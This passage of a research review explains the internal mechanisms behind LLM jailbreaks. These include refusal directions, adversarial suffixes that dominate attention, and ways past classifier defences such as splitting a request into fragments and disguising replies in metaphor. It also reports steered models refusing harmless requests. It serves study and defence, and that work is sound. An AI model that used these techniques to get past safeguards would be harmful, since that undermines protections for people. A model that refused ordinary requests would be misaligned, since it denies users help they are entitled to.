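Suppose a representation had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 3) for harmful instructions and (2, −1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. A new harmful request at (6, 2) has a strength of 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.2 along this direction. Removing the direction moves the request to (2.88, −2.16), where the strength is zero, without changing the part at right angles to the direction. Adding (3, 4) to a harmless request at (1, 0) raises its strength from 0.6 to 5.6.

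The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the direction at every layer and token sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced harmful text. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B, a small Google model, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

One direction therefore strongly influences refusal, but it may not be the only one. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes a 2025 finding by Wollschläger and colleagues of cones of directions that could each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each. The directions for safety refusals are closer to each other than to the directions for refusals that occur because the model lacks an ability or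 the request is too vague. But steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much, so they seem to share a common core.

It is harder to establish what the direction represents. The models refused the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so the two averages differ in both harmfulness and refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" could represent harm or danger instead. In that case, removing it would make a model fail to detect the harm. If the direction represents only refusal, a model without it could still detect the harm but not act on it.

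### Harm that the model registers but does not refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying cases where they come apart, namely harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They used three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and compared the last token of the user's text with the last token of the template. At each position they measured whether a representation $h$ was closer to the average for refused harmful requests, $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$, or to the average for answered harmless ones, $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$:

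$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}}).$$

A positive score places the request with the harmful ones. On average, the mistaken cases fell on opposite sides at the two positions:

| Request | End of the user's text | End of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Close to harmful requests | Close to answered requests |
| Harmless, but refused | Close to harmless requests | Close to refused requests |

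The representation at the end of the user's text thus depended mainly on whether the request was harmful, while the one at the end of the template depended mainly on whether the model would refuse. Vocabulary probably doesn't explain the first result, because harmless requests that models refuse often contain an alarming word, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill the lights in a room. A score based on words alone would have grouped these requests with the harmful ones.

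The template tokens after the user's text also affected how often the models refused. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 100% to 85% for Llama 2, from 96% to 59% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2. The models still refused most of these requests, so refusal doesn't form only at those tokens.

Subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, both measured at the end of the user's text, gives a harmfulness direction. This direction had little in common with the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either direction to the model's activations on harmless requests could make it refuse them, so refusals alone can't show whether the two directions do different things.

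To distinguish the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't, so "No", which sounds like a refusal, now meant that the request was harmless. When the researchers added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests, the answers began to change from "No" to "Certainly". When they added the refusal direction, the answers generally stayed at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The harmfulness direction therefore changed the model's judgment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly changed how likely the model was to use refusing words.

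Zhao and colleagues then examined three kinds of adversarial prompt: persuasive rewordings of a request, unreadable strings added to it (adversarial suffixes), and elaborate written templates that surround it. The persuasive rewordings sometimes lowered the harmfulness score until the request counted as harmless. The suffixes and templates generally lowered the refusal score, but in some cases the harmfulness score stayed high. A simple classifier based on the harmfulness score flagged 91% to 100% of the successful suffix prompts as harmful, depending on the model, but only 42% to 75% of the persuasive ones.

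The high figure for suffixes is not very surprising, because the harmful request is still in the prompt in plain words. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens prompts, recognised 98% to 100% of the same suffix prompts. Still, the result shows that the chat models had usable information about the harm when they failed to refuse. The evidence therefore suggests that models understand the harmful request in suffix prompts but fail to refuse it, while persuasive rewording sometimes seems to make them misjudge the request.

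Further training can have a similar effect. After Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of answering harmful requests, the models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of these requests hardly changed.

### The first few words of a reply

The probability of a whole reply is a product with one factor for each token,

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(t_k \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}).$$

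Safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens in a reply, according to work by Qi and colleagues that *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) builds on. If a reply has already begun with words of agreement, the model often continues with the harmful answer. Training could in principle change the probabilities of later tokens too, so that the model could turn back at any point in a harmful answer.

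Some invented figures show how much a reply's opening matters. Suppose safety training makes a model open 99% of its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, and only 5% of the other replies turn into refusals later. The model then answers about 1% of harmful requests. If an adversarial prompt lowers the share of refusing openings to 10%, the model answers about 86%, even though nothing has changed in how it behaves after its first words.

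Shallow safety training of this kind would fit the finding in *Talking Nonsense* that safety training gave no visible extra protection against prompts that made a model write a chosen harmful statement. It also fits the effect of encoded replies on GPT-4, because the first words of those replies would not have looked like the refusal openings the model had learned.

### How a suffix takes over the last tokens

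Ben-Tov and colleagues studied what an adversarial suffix does inside a model. They used the token search described earlier to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, each aimed at a single harmful request. They tried each suffix on 741 requests, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts. A separate model graded each reply from 0 to 1 by how harmful and useful it was, and a grade of at least 0.65 counted as a success. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

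Information moves between tokens only through attention, so the researchers could block it selectively. For 1,000 successful prompts, they stopped one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. Nearly every attack failed when they did this to the template tokens just before the reply. Doing it to other tokens, such as the first words of the reply, only occasionally made an attack fail.

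The suffix must do more than make the model open with a word like "Sure". To test whether such an opening is enough to get past shallow safety training, Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied one themselves and blocked the template tokens again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed.

They also ran the test in reverse. They took 300 failed prompts, each paired with a successful one for the same request, and copied the results of attention at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed prompts then succeeded. Extending the copy into the reply helped slightly more, and most of that gain came from the first few tokens.

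To measure how much each part of a prompt contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. In each layer, attention adds a vector $y$ to the representation of the last template token. This vector is the sum of contributions from all the tokens that can influence it, so it can be divided among the parts of the prompt. If $y_T$ is the total contribution of part $T$, the dominance of $T$ is

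$$D_T = \frac{y_T \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}.$$

The scores of all the parts add up to 1. Suppose the request contributes (1, 2), the suffix (5, 1) and the template (0, 1). The sum is (6, 4), whose squared length is 52:

| Part of the prompt | Contribution | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Request | (1, 2) | 14/52 ≈ 0.27 |
| Suffix | (5, 1) | 34/52 ≈ 0.65 |
| Template | (0, 1) | 4/52 ≈ 0.08 |

In Gemma2-2B, the suffixes found by the search had over 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including random words, irrelevant facts, style instructions and handwritten adversarial prompts. The request's contribution shrank at the same time. In one example, it began to fade after the seventh layer and gradually vanished, while the suffix became dominant after the fifteenth.

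Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes at the layer where the relationship was strongest. The trend persisted when Ben-Tov and colleagues measured dominance only on prompts that the model had refused, so it isn't just a side effect of success. But the correlation leaves much of the difference between suffixes unexplained, and the dominance score measures only how much a suffix contributes, not what that contribution represents in the model.

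If dominance is what makes these suffixes work, reducing it should make them fail. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the 1% of contributions from the user's text to the template tokens that had the highest attention weights, and cut each to a tenth of its size. The method doesn't need to know whether a prompt contains a suffix or where it starts. They tried it on sets of prompts of which about 60% had succeeded:

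| Model | Success before | Success after | Change in general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60% | 9% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16% | −0.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 24% | −0.6 points |

This supports the diagnosis for three models. But the suffixes came from searches on the unmodified models, so the figures don't show whether a new search on the modified models would find suffixes that work.

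### Why one suffix works on many requests

An adversarial suffix made for one request often works on others. If suffixes worked by changing how a model interprets the request, they should transfer best to requests with similar meanings. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested this prediction on four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

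Similarity of meaning explained less than 5% of the variation in success, whether it was computed from the model's own representations or from a separate embedding model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

A much better predictor was how far the suffix moved the prompt away from refusal. If $a$ is the representation of the request alone, $a'$ its representation with the suffix and $v$ the refusal direction, the push is

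$$\Delta = a \cdot v - a' \cdot v .$$

Ball and colleagues combined this measure with two others in one statistical model: the strength of the refusal signal before the suffix, and the size of any shift at right angles to the refusal direction. The figures below are coefficients for a rise of one standard deviation in each measure. A positive coefficient means the suffix is more likely to succeed as that measure rises.

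| Measure | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Refusal signal before the suffix | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Shift at right angles | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

With the other measures at their averages, a coefficient of 1.06 multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9, and one of 3.61 multiplies them by about 37. The push was the strongest factor in every model except Vicuna, where the original refusal signal mattered more. Every coefficient was statistically significant except the one for the original refusal signal in Llama 3.2. The measures also explained only about 19% of the variation in that model, compared with 50% to 69% in the others.

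These results suggest that a suffix acts on the signal that leads to a refusal, which harmful requests share, and that the requests' particular subjects matter little. But the results are correlations, and all 100 requests came from one collection of harmful questions, which limited how much their similarity varied and made any effect of similarity harder to detect.

Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which was hard to attack, worked better on Qwen2.5 than suffixes made on Qwen2.5 did on Llama 3.2. For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5, a larger push was again associated with success. In the other direction, too few attacks succeeded for Ball and colleagues to find any significant relationship.

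### Safety concepts that shift before the reply

A refusal direction is one signal among many. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger set of named directions, based on 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts related to AI safety, such as honest pursuit of a goal versus exploiting the reward system. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories illustrating each side. The vector for a pair is the difference between a model's average representations of the two sets of stories, which is the same calculation that produces the refusal direction.

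The researchers checked that the vectors also detected their concepts in real conversations and web pages, and that adding a vector to a model's representations pushed its replies towards the concept. They then compared the representations of harmful requests with and without an adversarial suffix at the last template token, before the model had written anything. With the suffix, the largest shifts were towards concepts such as generating harmful content, disclosing secrets and pursuing a substitute for the real goal. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher.

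When Scherbakov and colleagues steered the models away from the shifted concepts, the replies became less harmful. As a control, they steered along random directions by a matching amount. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Model | No steering | Random directions | Away from the shifted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.377 | 0.079 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.201 |

Random steering produced a third of the drop in Qwen3-8B, which may mean that almost any disturbance can spoil a suffix in that model, much as changing one token spoiled most of the unreadable prompts in *Talking Nonsense*. The rest of the drop depended on the chosen directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the drop was smaller, but nearly all of it depended on the chosen directions. Steering did not make the models refuse more harmless requests.

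The names of the concepts are less certain than their effects. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high reading can come from a related direction instead of the named one. Among 1,036 pairs, some of the most strongly shifted will have suggestive names by chance. The cipher vector may simply respond to strings of unusual symbols, so its shift doesn't establish that Qwen3-8B takes the suffix for a cipher. "Generating harmful content" is ambiguous too. It could describe what the model takes the request to be about, or it could mean that the model is about to comply, in which case the vector may largely overlap with the refusal direction.

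### Drowned out, suppressed or shifted

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that a successful suffix outweighs the request, Ball and colleagues found that it suppresses refusal, and Scherbakov and colleagues found that it shifts safety concepts. These findings may describe the same process. If the suffix supplies most of the information that the template tokens receive, less of the harmful request reaches them, the refusal signal there stays weak, and the safety concepts measured at the same tokens move towards compliance.

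Arditi and colleagues observed the first two steps together, but only for one suffix on one 1.8-billion-parameter model. The suffix reduced the strength of the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that normally contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

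A model keeps its representation of a request even when a suffix draws attention away from it. Tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so the suffix cannot change the representations of the words before it, and the tokens of the reply can still attend to those words directly. That would explain how a model can write a relevant answer even though the template tokens received so little information from the question. It also fits an earlier result by Zou and colleagues, cited by Arditi and colleagues, that suffixes did not significantly alter a model's representation of harmfulness.

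Each team mainly intervened on the quantity it was measuring, so the experiments don't establish which change causes which. A better test would combine the interventions on the same model and the same set of successful prompts. Researchers could block the template tokens from attending to the suffix, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did, while holding the refusal signal at the low level the suffix had produced. If the model still complied, reducing the request's influence on those tokens would work through the refusal direction. If it refused, the request must affect the decision in some other way. Researchers could also remove each concept vector's component along the refusal direction, then steer with what remains. If attacks still failed, the concepts must have an effect independent of that direction.

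Neither test would show whether the model still registers the request as harmful. To find out, researchers could keep the suffix in place and add Zhao and colleagues' question about harm. Since these suffixes come from a search for agreeing replies, they might produce "Certainly" either way. Researchers would therefore also need to ask a second version of the question, in which "Certainly" means that the request is harmless. A model that registers the harm should give opposite answers to the two versions, while one that agrees only because of the suffix would say "Certainly" to both.

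### From small open models to frontier models

Most of the evidence about model internals comes from models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models with up to 72 billion, but they caution that their findings may not hold for larger or proprietary ones. Researchers still extract this direction from newer small models, such as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026). Outside researchers generally can't extract it from closed models.

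The suffix results are the least safe to generalize. They vary even among small models, with weak coefficients for Llama 3.2 and uneven effects from steering, and they cover only one family of search methods. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so a refusal could form during the reasoning, long after the template tokens these studies focus on. Commercial systems may also screen prompts and replies with separate classifiers, so the product may not share the model's weaknesses.

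Mismatched generalisation is more likely to apply to frontier models. Wei and colleagues found it in leading models of 2023, and the argument depends on what the pretraining and safety training data cover, whatever the size of the model. We can't infer from this how large the gap is today, because developers can extend safety training to any form of language they think of. But safety training also has to cover each new form that a model learns to read. Using a weaker model as a filter would not close the gap, since it may be unable to read requests that the stronger model can answer.

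## What narrows the gap and how far it helps

Some remedies change a model so that it responds to the same features of an input as people do. Others leave its concepts unchanged and try to block or rewrite the inputs that exploit them. Most evidence on changing models comes from image networks, and most evidence on blocking inputs comes from chatbots.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to lower its loss $L$, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the right label $y$. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging permitted version of each image:

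$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\,\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 8/255} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The maximum is the attack, in which a program searches for the change $\delta$ to each training image that raises the loss most, without changing any pixel value by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed image. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a common method in which each attack takes ten gradient steps. Each gradient step moves every pixel value up or down by 2 brightness steps, and the program then trims any total change larger than 8. With these attacks, a round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

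A simple case shows why the gradients of such a network look more meaningful to people. Suppose the score for "dog" adds up pixel values, each multiplied by a weight. The table compares two invented cues. "Difference" is how far each pixel value in a typical dog photograph is from the midpoint between dogs and cats.

| Cue | Pixel values | Difference | Weight | Evidence for "dog" | Most an attacker can remove |
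|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint texture | 3,072 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 9.6 |
| Ear outline | 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.6 |

Whatever the weights are, the attacker can reverse the texture but not the outline, because a cue survives only if its difference is larger than 8/255, or about 0.03. Adversarial training therefore moves weight from the texture to the outline. The gradient of this score is the list of weights, so a picture of the gradient would now show ears instead of faint speckle. A search that followed the gradient from random noise would have to produce something like ears to raise the score.

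Real networks are not this simple, but the experiments fit the explanation. The most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied produced a few recognisable dogs and horses, and adversarial training made Feather and colleagues' metamers easier for people to recognise. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that altered images fool people more easily if the attack targets an adversarially trained network.

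### How far scale helps

On CIFAR-10, the best networks label nearly all unaltered images correctly, but the record for robust accuracy was only 71% when Bartoldson and colleagues began their study. To find out whether scale could close the gap, they trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss from these quantities. If the synthetic images were as good as real ones, one of the formulas would be

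$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. $E$ doesn't shrink, so it sets the limit.

The formulas suggested that the earlier record holder was too large for the amount of its training data. With the same amount of computation, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for an earlier network of 267 million. The best network in the study reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images.

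Further gains from scale seem to require a huge amount of computation. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. This is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the best network, and 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time would need roughly 3,000 years to do it. An extrapolation this long is uncertain, but it suggests that adversarial training in its present form won't reach human performance through scale alone.

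### Attacked images that people also mislabel

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the predicted limit might come from the test itself. The attack fooled their best network on 2,629 of 10,000 test images, so three team members and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of those 2,629. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the human labellers chose the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had made the picture look like something else. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

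| | All images | Without invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The human estimate assumes that people would correctly label every image that the network got right. It comes from only three people, all on the research team, who also mislabelled some of the tiny pictures before they were altered. The estimate matches the limit of about 90% in the formulas, but this may be partly a coincidence, since one figure describes people and the other networks of unlimited size.

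It is more certain that a ceiling exists than how high it is. If a picture were changed to look like a different animal and a network kept the original label, the network would score as robust but disagree with people about what the picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of error in classifiers whose labels provably stayed the same under small changes. But the ceiling explains only part of the gap, because 72% of the images that fooled the network were still valid.

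### Training towards human similarity judgments

Adversarial training uses no information about how people see. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) trained vision models directly on human similarity judgments. The work has since appeared in *Nature* (Google DeepMind, 2025).

The main obstacle was a shortage of human data. The odd-one-out choices for THINGS cover only 1,854 objects, and models trained directly on them usually became worse at recognising other images. The researchers therefore used the choices to build a "teacher" that could imitate people on new photographs. They took SigLIP, a network that matches images with captions, and learned a linear transformation of its vectors that reproduced people's choices and how divided people were over each one. The teacher agreed with 61.7% of the human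 choices in a test set, where the highest achievable score was about 66.7%.

For each triplet of ImageNet photographs, the teacher then gave each of the three pairs a probability of being the most similar. Other vision models, the "students", learned to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original parameters. Before training, one student represented lizards close to some plants and fruits that shared their colours and textures. Afterwards, it represented lizards closer to other animals.

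To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. These are the results for a standard vision transformer, measured by how often it agreed with the majority of people:

| Type of triplet | Before | After | One person with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1% | 67.7% | 61.9% |
| Items within one category | 46.0% | 60.0% | 65.9% |
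| Two items from one category, one from another | 88.7% | 94.0% | 89.2% |

The improvement was largest for broad categories, where the model had been close to chance (33%). It then predicted the majority's choice better than a typical participant did.

The trained models also did better on most practical tests. When they learned new categories from one example each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. However, in a control experiment, students of the same teacher without the human data gained nearly as much. The human judgments added a small but consistent improvement, so the models' closer match to people explains only a small part of this gain.

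Google DeepMind's claim that the method improves robustness is based on tests of ordinary robustness, including tests on new kinds of examples, corrupted pictures and ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Scores on corrupted pictures improved slightly on average but got slightly worse for SigLIP models.

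None of this shows that the models would resist an optimised attack. In the same paper, an adversarially trained vision transformer scored 8.8% on ImageNet-A and an ordinary one scored 11.3%, which suggests that ImageNet-A is a poor guide to such resistance. The training method also gives no strong reason to expect resistance, because it uses only photographs and so places no direct limit on how far a tiny, carefully chosen change can move an image's representation.

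### Filters for improbable text

For a language model, the simplest way to stop an unreadable prompt is to reject text that a model finds very improbable. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log P(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})\Bigr).$$

A perplexity of 20 means the tokens had a typical probability of 1 in 20. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by an adversarial suffix of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 37, because the ordinary tokens dominate the average. A filter can avoid missing the suffix by checking a short window of tokens at a time. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) found that how well this works depends heavily on the lengths of the window and the suffix.

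According to the review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), such filters wrongly flag few legitimate messages, because people rarely write anything so improbable. Some false alarms remain, and *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* suggests that sending suspicious prompts on to other defences is more useful than rejecting them outright.

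A perplexity filter can't catch fluent prompts, because it measures how predictable the wording is, not what the prompt asks for. A role-play scenario or a persuasive rewording is ordinary prose with about the same perplexity as a harmless message, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also reject ordinary messages. Attackers can also penalize improbable text when they search for a prompt. In 2023, searches that did this still had trouble getting past the filter, but Melamed and colleagues' evil twins kept much of their effect under a similar penalty.

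### Paraphrasing the prompt

A second model can paraphrase the user's prompt before the chatbot receives it. Like the normalisation of lookalike characters, this changes the tokens while trying to keep the meaning a person would understand. Paraphrasing works against unreadable prompts because they are fragile. Changing one token stopped most of those in *Talking Nonsense* from working. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, paraphrasing reduced the success rate of adversarial suffixes on two early chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco, to nearly the level without any attack.

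Paraphrasing a prompt doesn't block it, but it can lose details that the user cared about. The same paper therefore recommends paraphrasing mainly for prompts that a detector has flagged. A user whose message is flagged by mistake then gets an answer to a paraphrase instead of a refusal. The paper also warns that an attacker with access to the models' parameters could probably find prompts that still work after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing also wouldn't stop a harmful request written in fluent language, because a good paraphrase keeps its meaning. Many defences that were reported to work have since failed against attacks adapted to them, so these early successes are weak evidence of how well either method would work today.

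### Training on perturbed representations

Text has no equivalent of a tiny change to every pixel, which makes adversarial training harder to apply to a language model. One solution is to change the model's internal representations instead. If $h(x)$ is the representation of prompt $x$ at some layer and $g_\theta$ is the rest of the model, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\,\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L\bigl(g_\theta(h(x)+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr],$$

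where $y$ is now the desired reply, such as a refusal. The training program can use the gradient freely here, because $\delta$ doesn't have to match any token.

This approach addresses the weakness that Ball and colleagues measured, where suffixes succeed by pushing a prompt's representation away from refusal. A model that learned to refuse despite this push might resist suffixes nobody has found yet. Ben-Tov and colleagues' method also acts inside the model, but it weakens the strongest attention to the user's text and requires no further training.

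If $\epsilon$ is too small, real prompts can move the representation further than any change used in training. If it is too large, the training covers changes that no prompt could cause, and the model may start to refuse harmless requests whose representations lie close to those of harmful ones. A fair evaluation would therefore measure wrongful refusals as well as blocked attacks.

### Separate classifiers for prompts and replies

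A developer can also leave the chatbot unchanged and train other models to check its prompts and replies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from Anthropic, meant to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Language models use it to generate example prompts and replies, then translate and paraphrase them, and disguise them with known adversarial techniques. The researchers train one classifier on these examples to judge prompts and another to judge replies.

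The varied examples address mismatched generalisation, the gap between the forms of language a model can read and those its safety training covers. The reply classifier also compensates for safety training that mainly affects the first few words of a reply. It rescores the reply after every token and can stop it at any point, even if the reply began by agreeing to the request.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten of its forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found a method that got answers to all ten even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the prototype that withstood these attacks also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, trained on chemical weapons only, blocked over 95% of adversarial prompts in an automated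 test, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. It raised refusals in real use by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways past a system with separate classifiers. Attackers could scatter a request in pieces through harmless text and have the chatbot reassemble it. They could also have the chatbot disguise its reply, for example in metaphors that made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt. Both tricks work because neither classifier sees the whole conversation, but they also make the chatbot less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one such disguise and to 49% with another.

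The researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads each reply together with its prompt. Because it is expensive to run on everything, they also built a two-stage version, in which a smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one. Paid testers tried to get past each system. The table counts methods that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

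| System | Methods found | Test queries | Methods per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |

Testers found two methods against the exchange classifier, compared with about four expected at the first system's rate, a difference that could easily be luck. They found five against the two-stage version, compared with about 11 expected at the same rate. Luck is a less likely explanation for that difference, although the questions and rewards had changed by then.

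The final system adds a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the numbers the chatbot computes anyway. If $\psi_t$ is the chatbot's representation at token $t$, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. During training, the probe's scores are averages over several neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token can't condemn a whole reply. The probe checks every exchange, and a larger classifier joins it for the suspicious ones.

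A probe works from the chatbot's own representations, so unlike a weaker separate filter, it can't fall behind the chatbot in reading unusual forms of language. Zhao and colleagues' classifier, which also used a model's representations, recognised nearly all successful suffix prompts as harmful but missed many persuasive rewordings. This suggests that probes work because a model can represent a prompt as harmful even when it complies, but that they may fail on persuasive rewordings.

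When Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in the background on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Some of those may have been harmful, so it would wrongly refuse at most that share. It needed a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found one method that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

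This is the strongest measured result for blocking harmful requests to a chatbot, but it covers only one area of harm, and the developer ran the tests. Success with paid testers also doesn't rule out failure against more determined attackers. Nobody in the paid programme found a fully general method against the two-stage version either, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues say that no defence is perfectly robust.

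### Whether robustness requires human-like concepts

Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks cannot become robust until the set of images they assign to each concept has as few dimensions as the set people assign to it. In their 18 networks, the number of dimensions fell as robust accuracy rose. Bartoldson and colleagues' findings are consistent with this view, because some image changes that fooled their best network fooled people in the same way.

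But one of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43.21% even though its samples looked like noise for every class. A network can therefore be fairly robust without human-like concepts. Human-level robustness may still require them, but no network has reached it, so nobody can check yet.

Classifiers can block many attacks on a chatbot even if the chatbot's own concepts stay the same. The classifiers still need to recognise harm roughly as people do, since they learn from rules that people write. Recognising harm isn't sufficient, however, because some models in Zhao and colleagues' experiments represented a request as harmful and answered it anyway.

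In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) give the broadest evidence on whether matching people more closely is enough to make image networks robust. They attacked 118 networks with changes of at most one brightness step and compared the results with the networks' scores on 106 benchmarks, which covered similarity to brain recordings, similarity to human behaviour and performance on engineering tasks. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack, and average similarity to behaviour at most 7.1%. Many of the behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness to larger changes.

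A few benchmarks predicted robustness much better. Some compared a network's responses to textures with recordings from early visual areas of the brain. Others used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and measured how often the network classified them by shape. This fits the example of the ear outline, because a small change can disturb a texture more easily than a shape. With 106 benchmarks, though, a few could correlate strongly by chance.

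Hoak and colleagues also excluded seven networks whose first stage is modelled on the brain's visual system, because the study's standard attack didn't work properly on them. The researchers suspect that earlier reports overestimated how robust these networks are.

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) is more favourable to human-like representations, linking them to lower susceptibility to attack. But it describes a U-shaped relationship, in which models that match people moderately well do worst. A model that represents things very differently from people could therefore become easier to fool as it becomes more human-like. Hoak and colleagues fitted straight lines to their data, which could make a U-shaped relationship look weak.

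These studies compare networks that also differ in design and training data, so they can't isolate the effect of human-like concepts. Muttenthaler and colleagues' student networks would make a better test. Each has two versions, and only the first version's teacher network learned from human judgments. If the first version resisted optimised attacks better than the second, the human judgments would be the likely reason.
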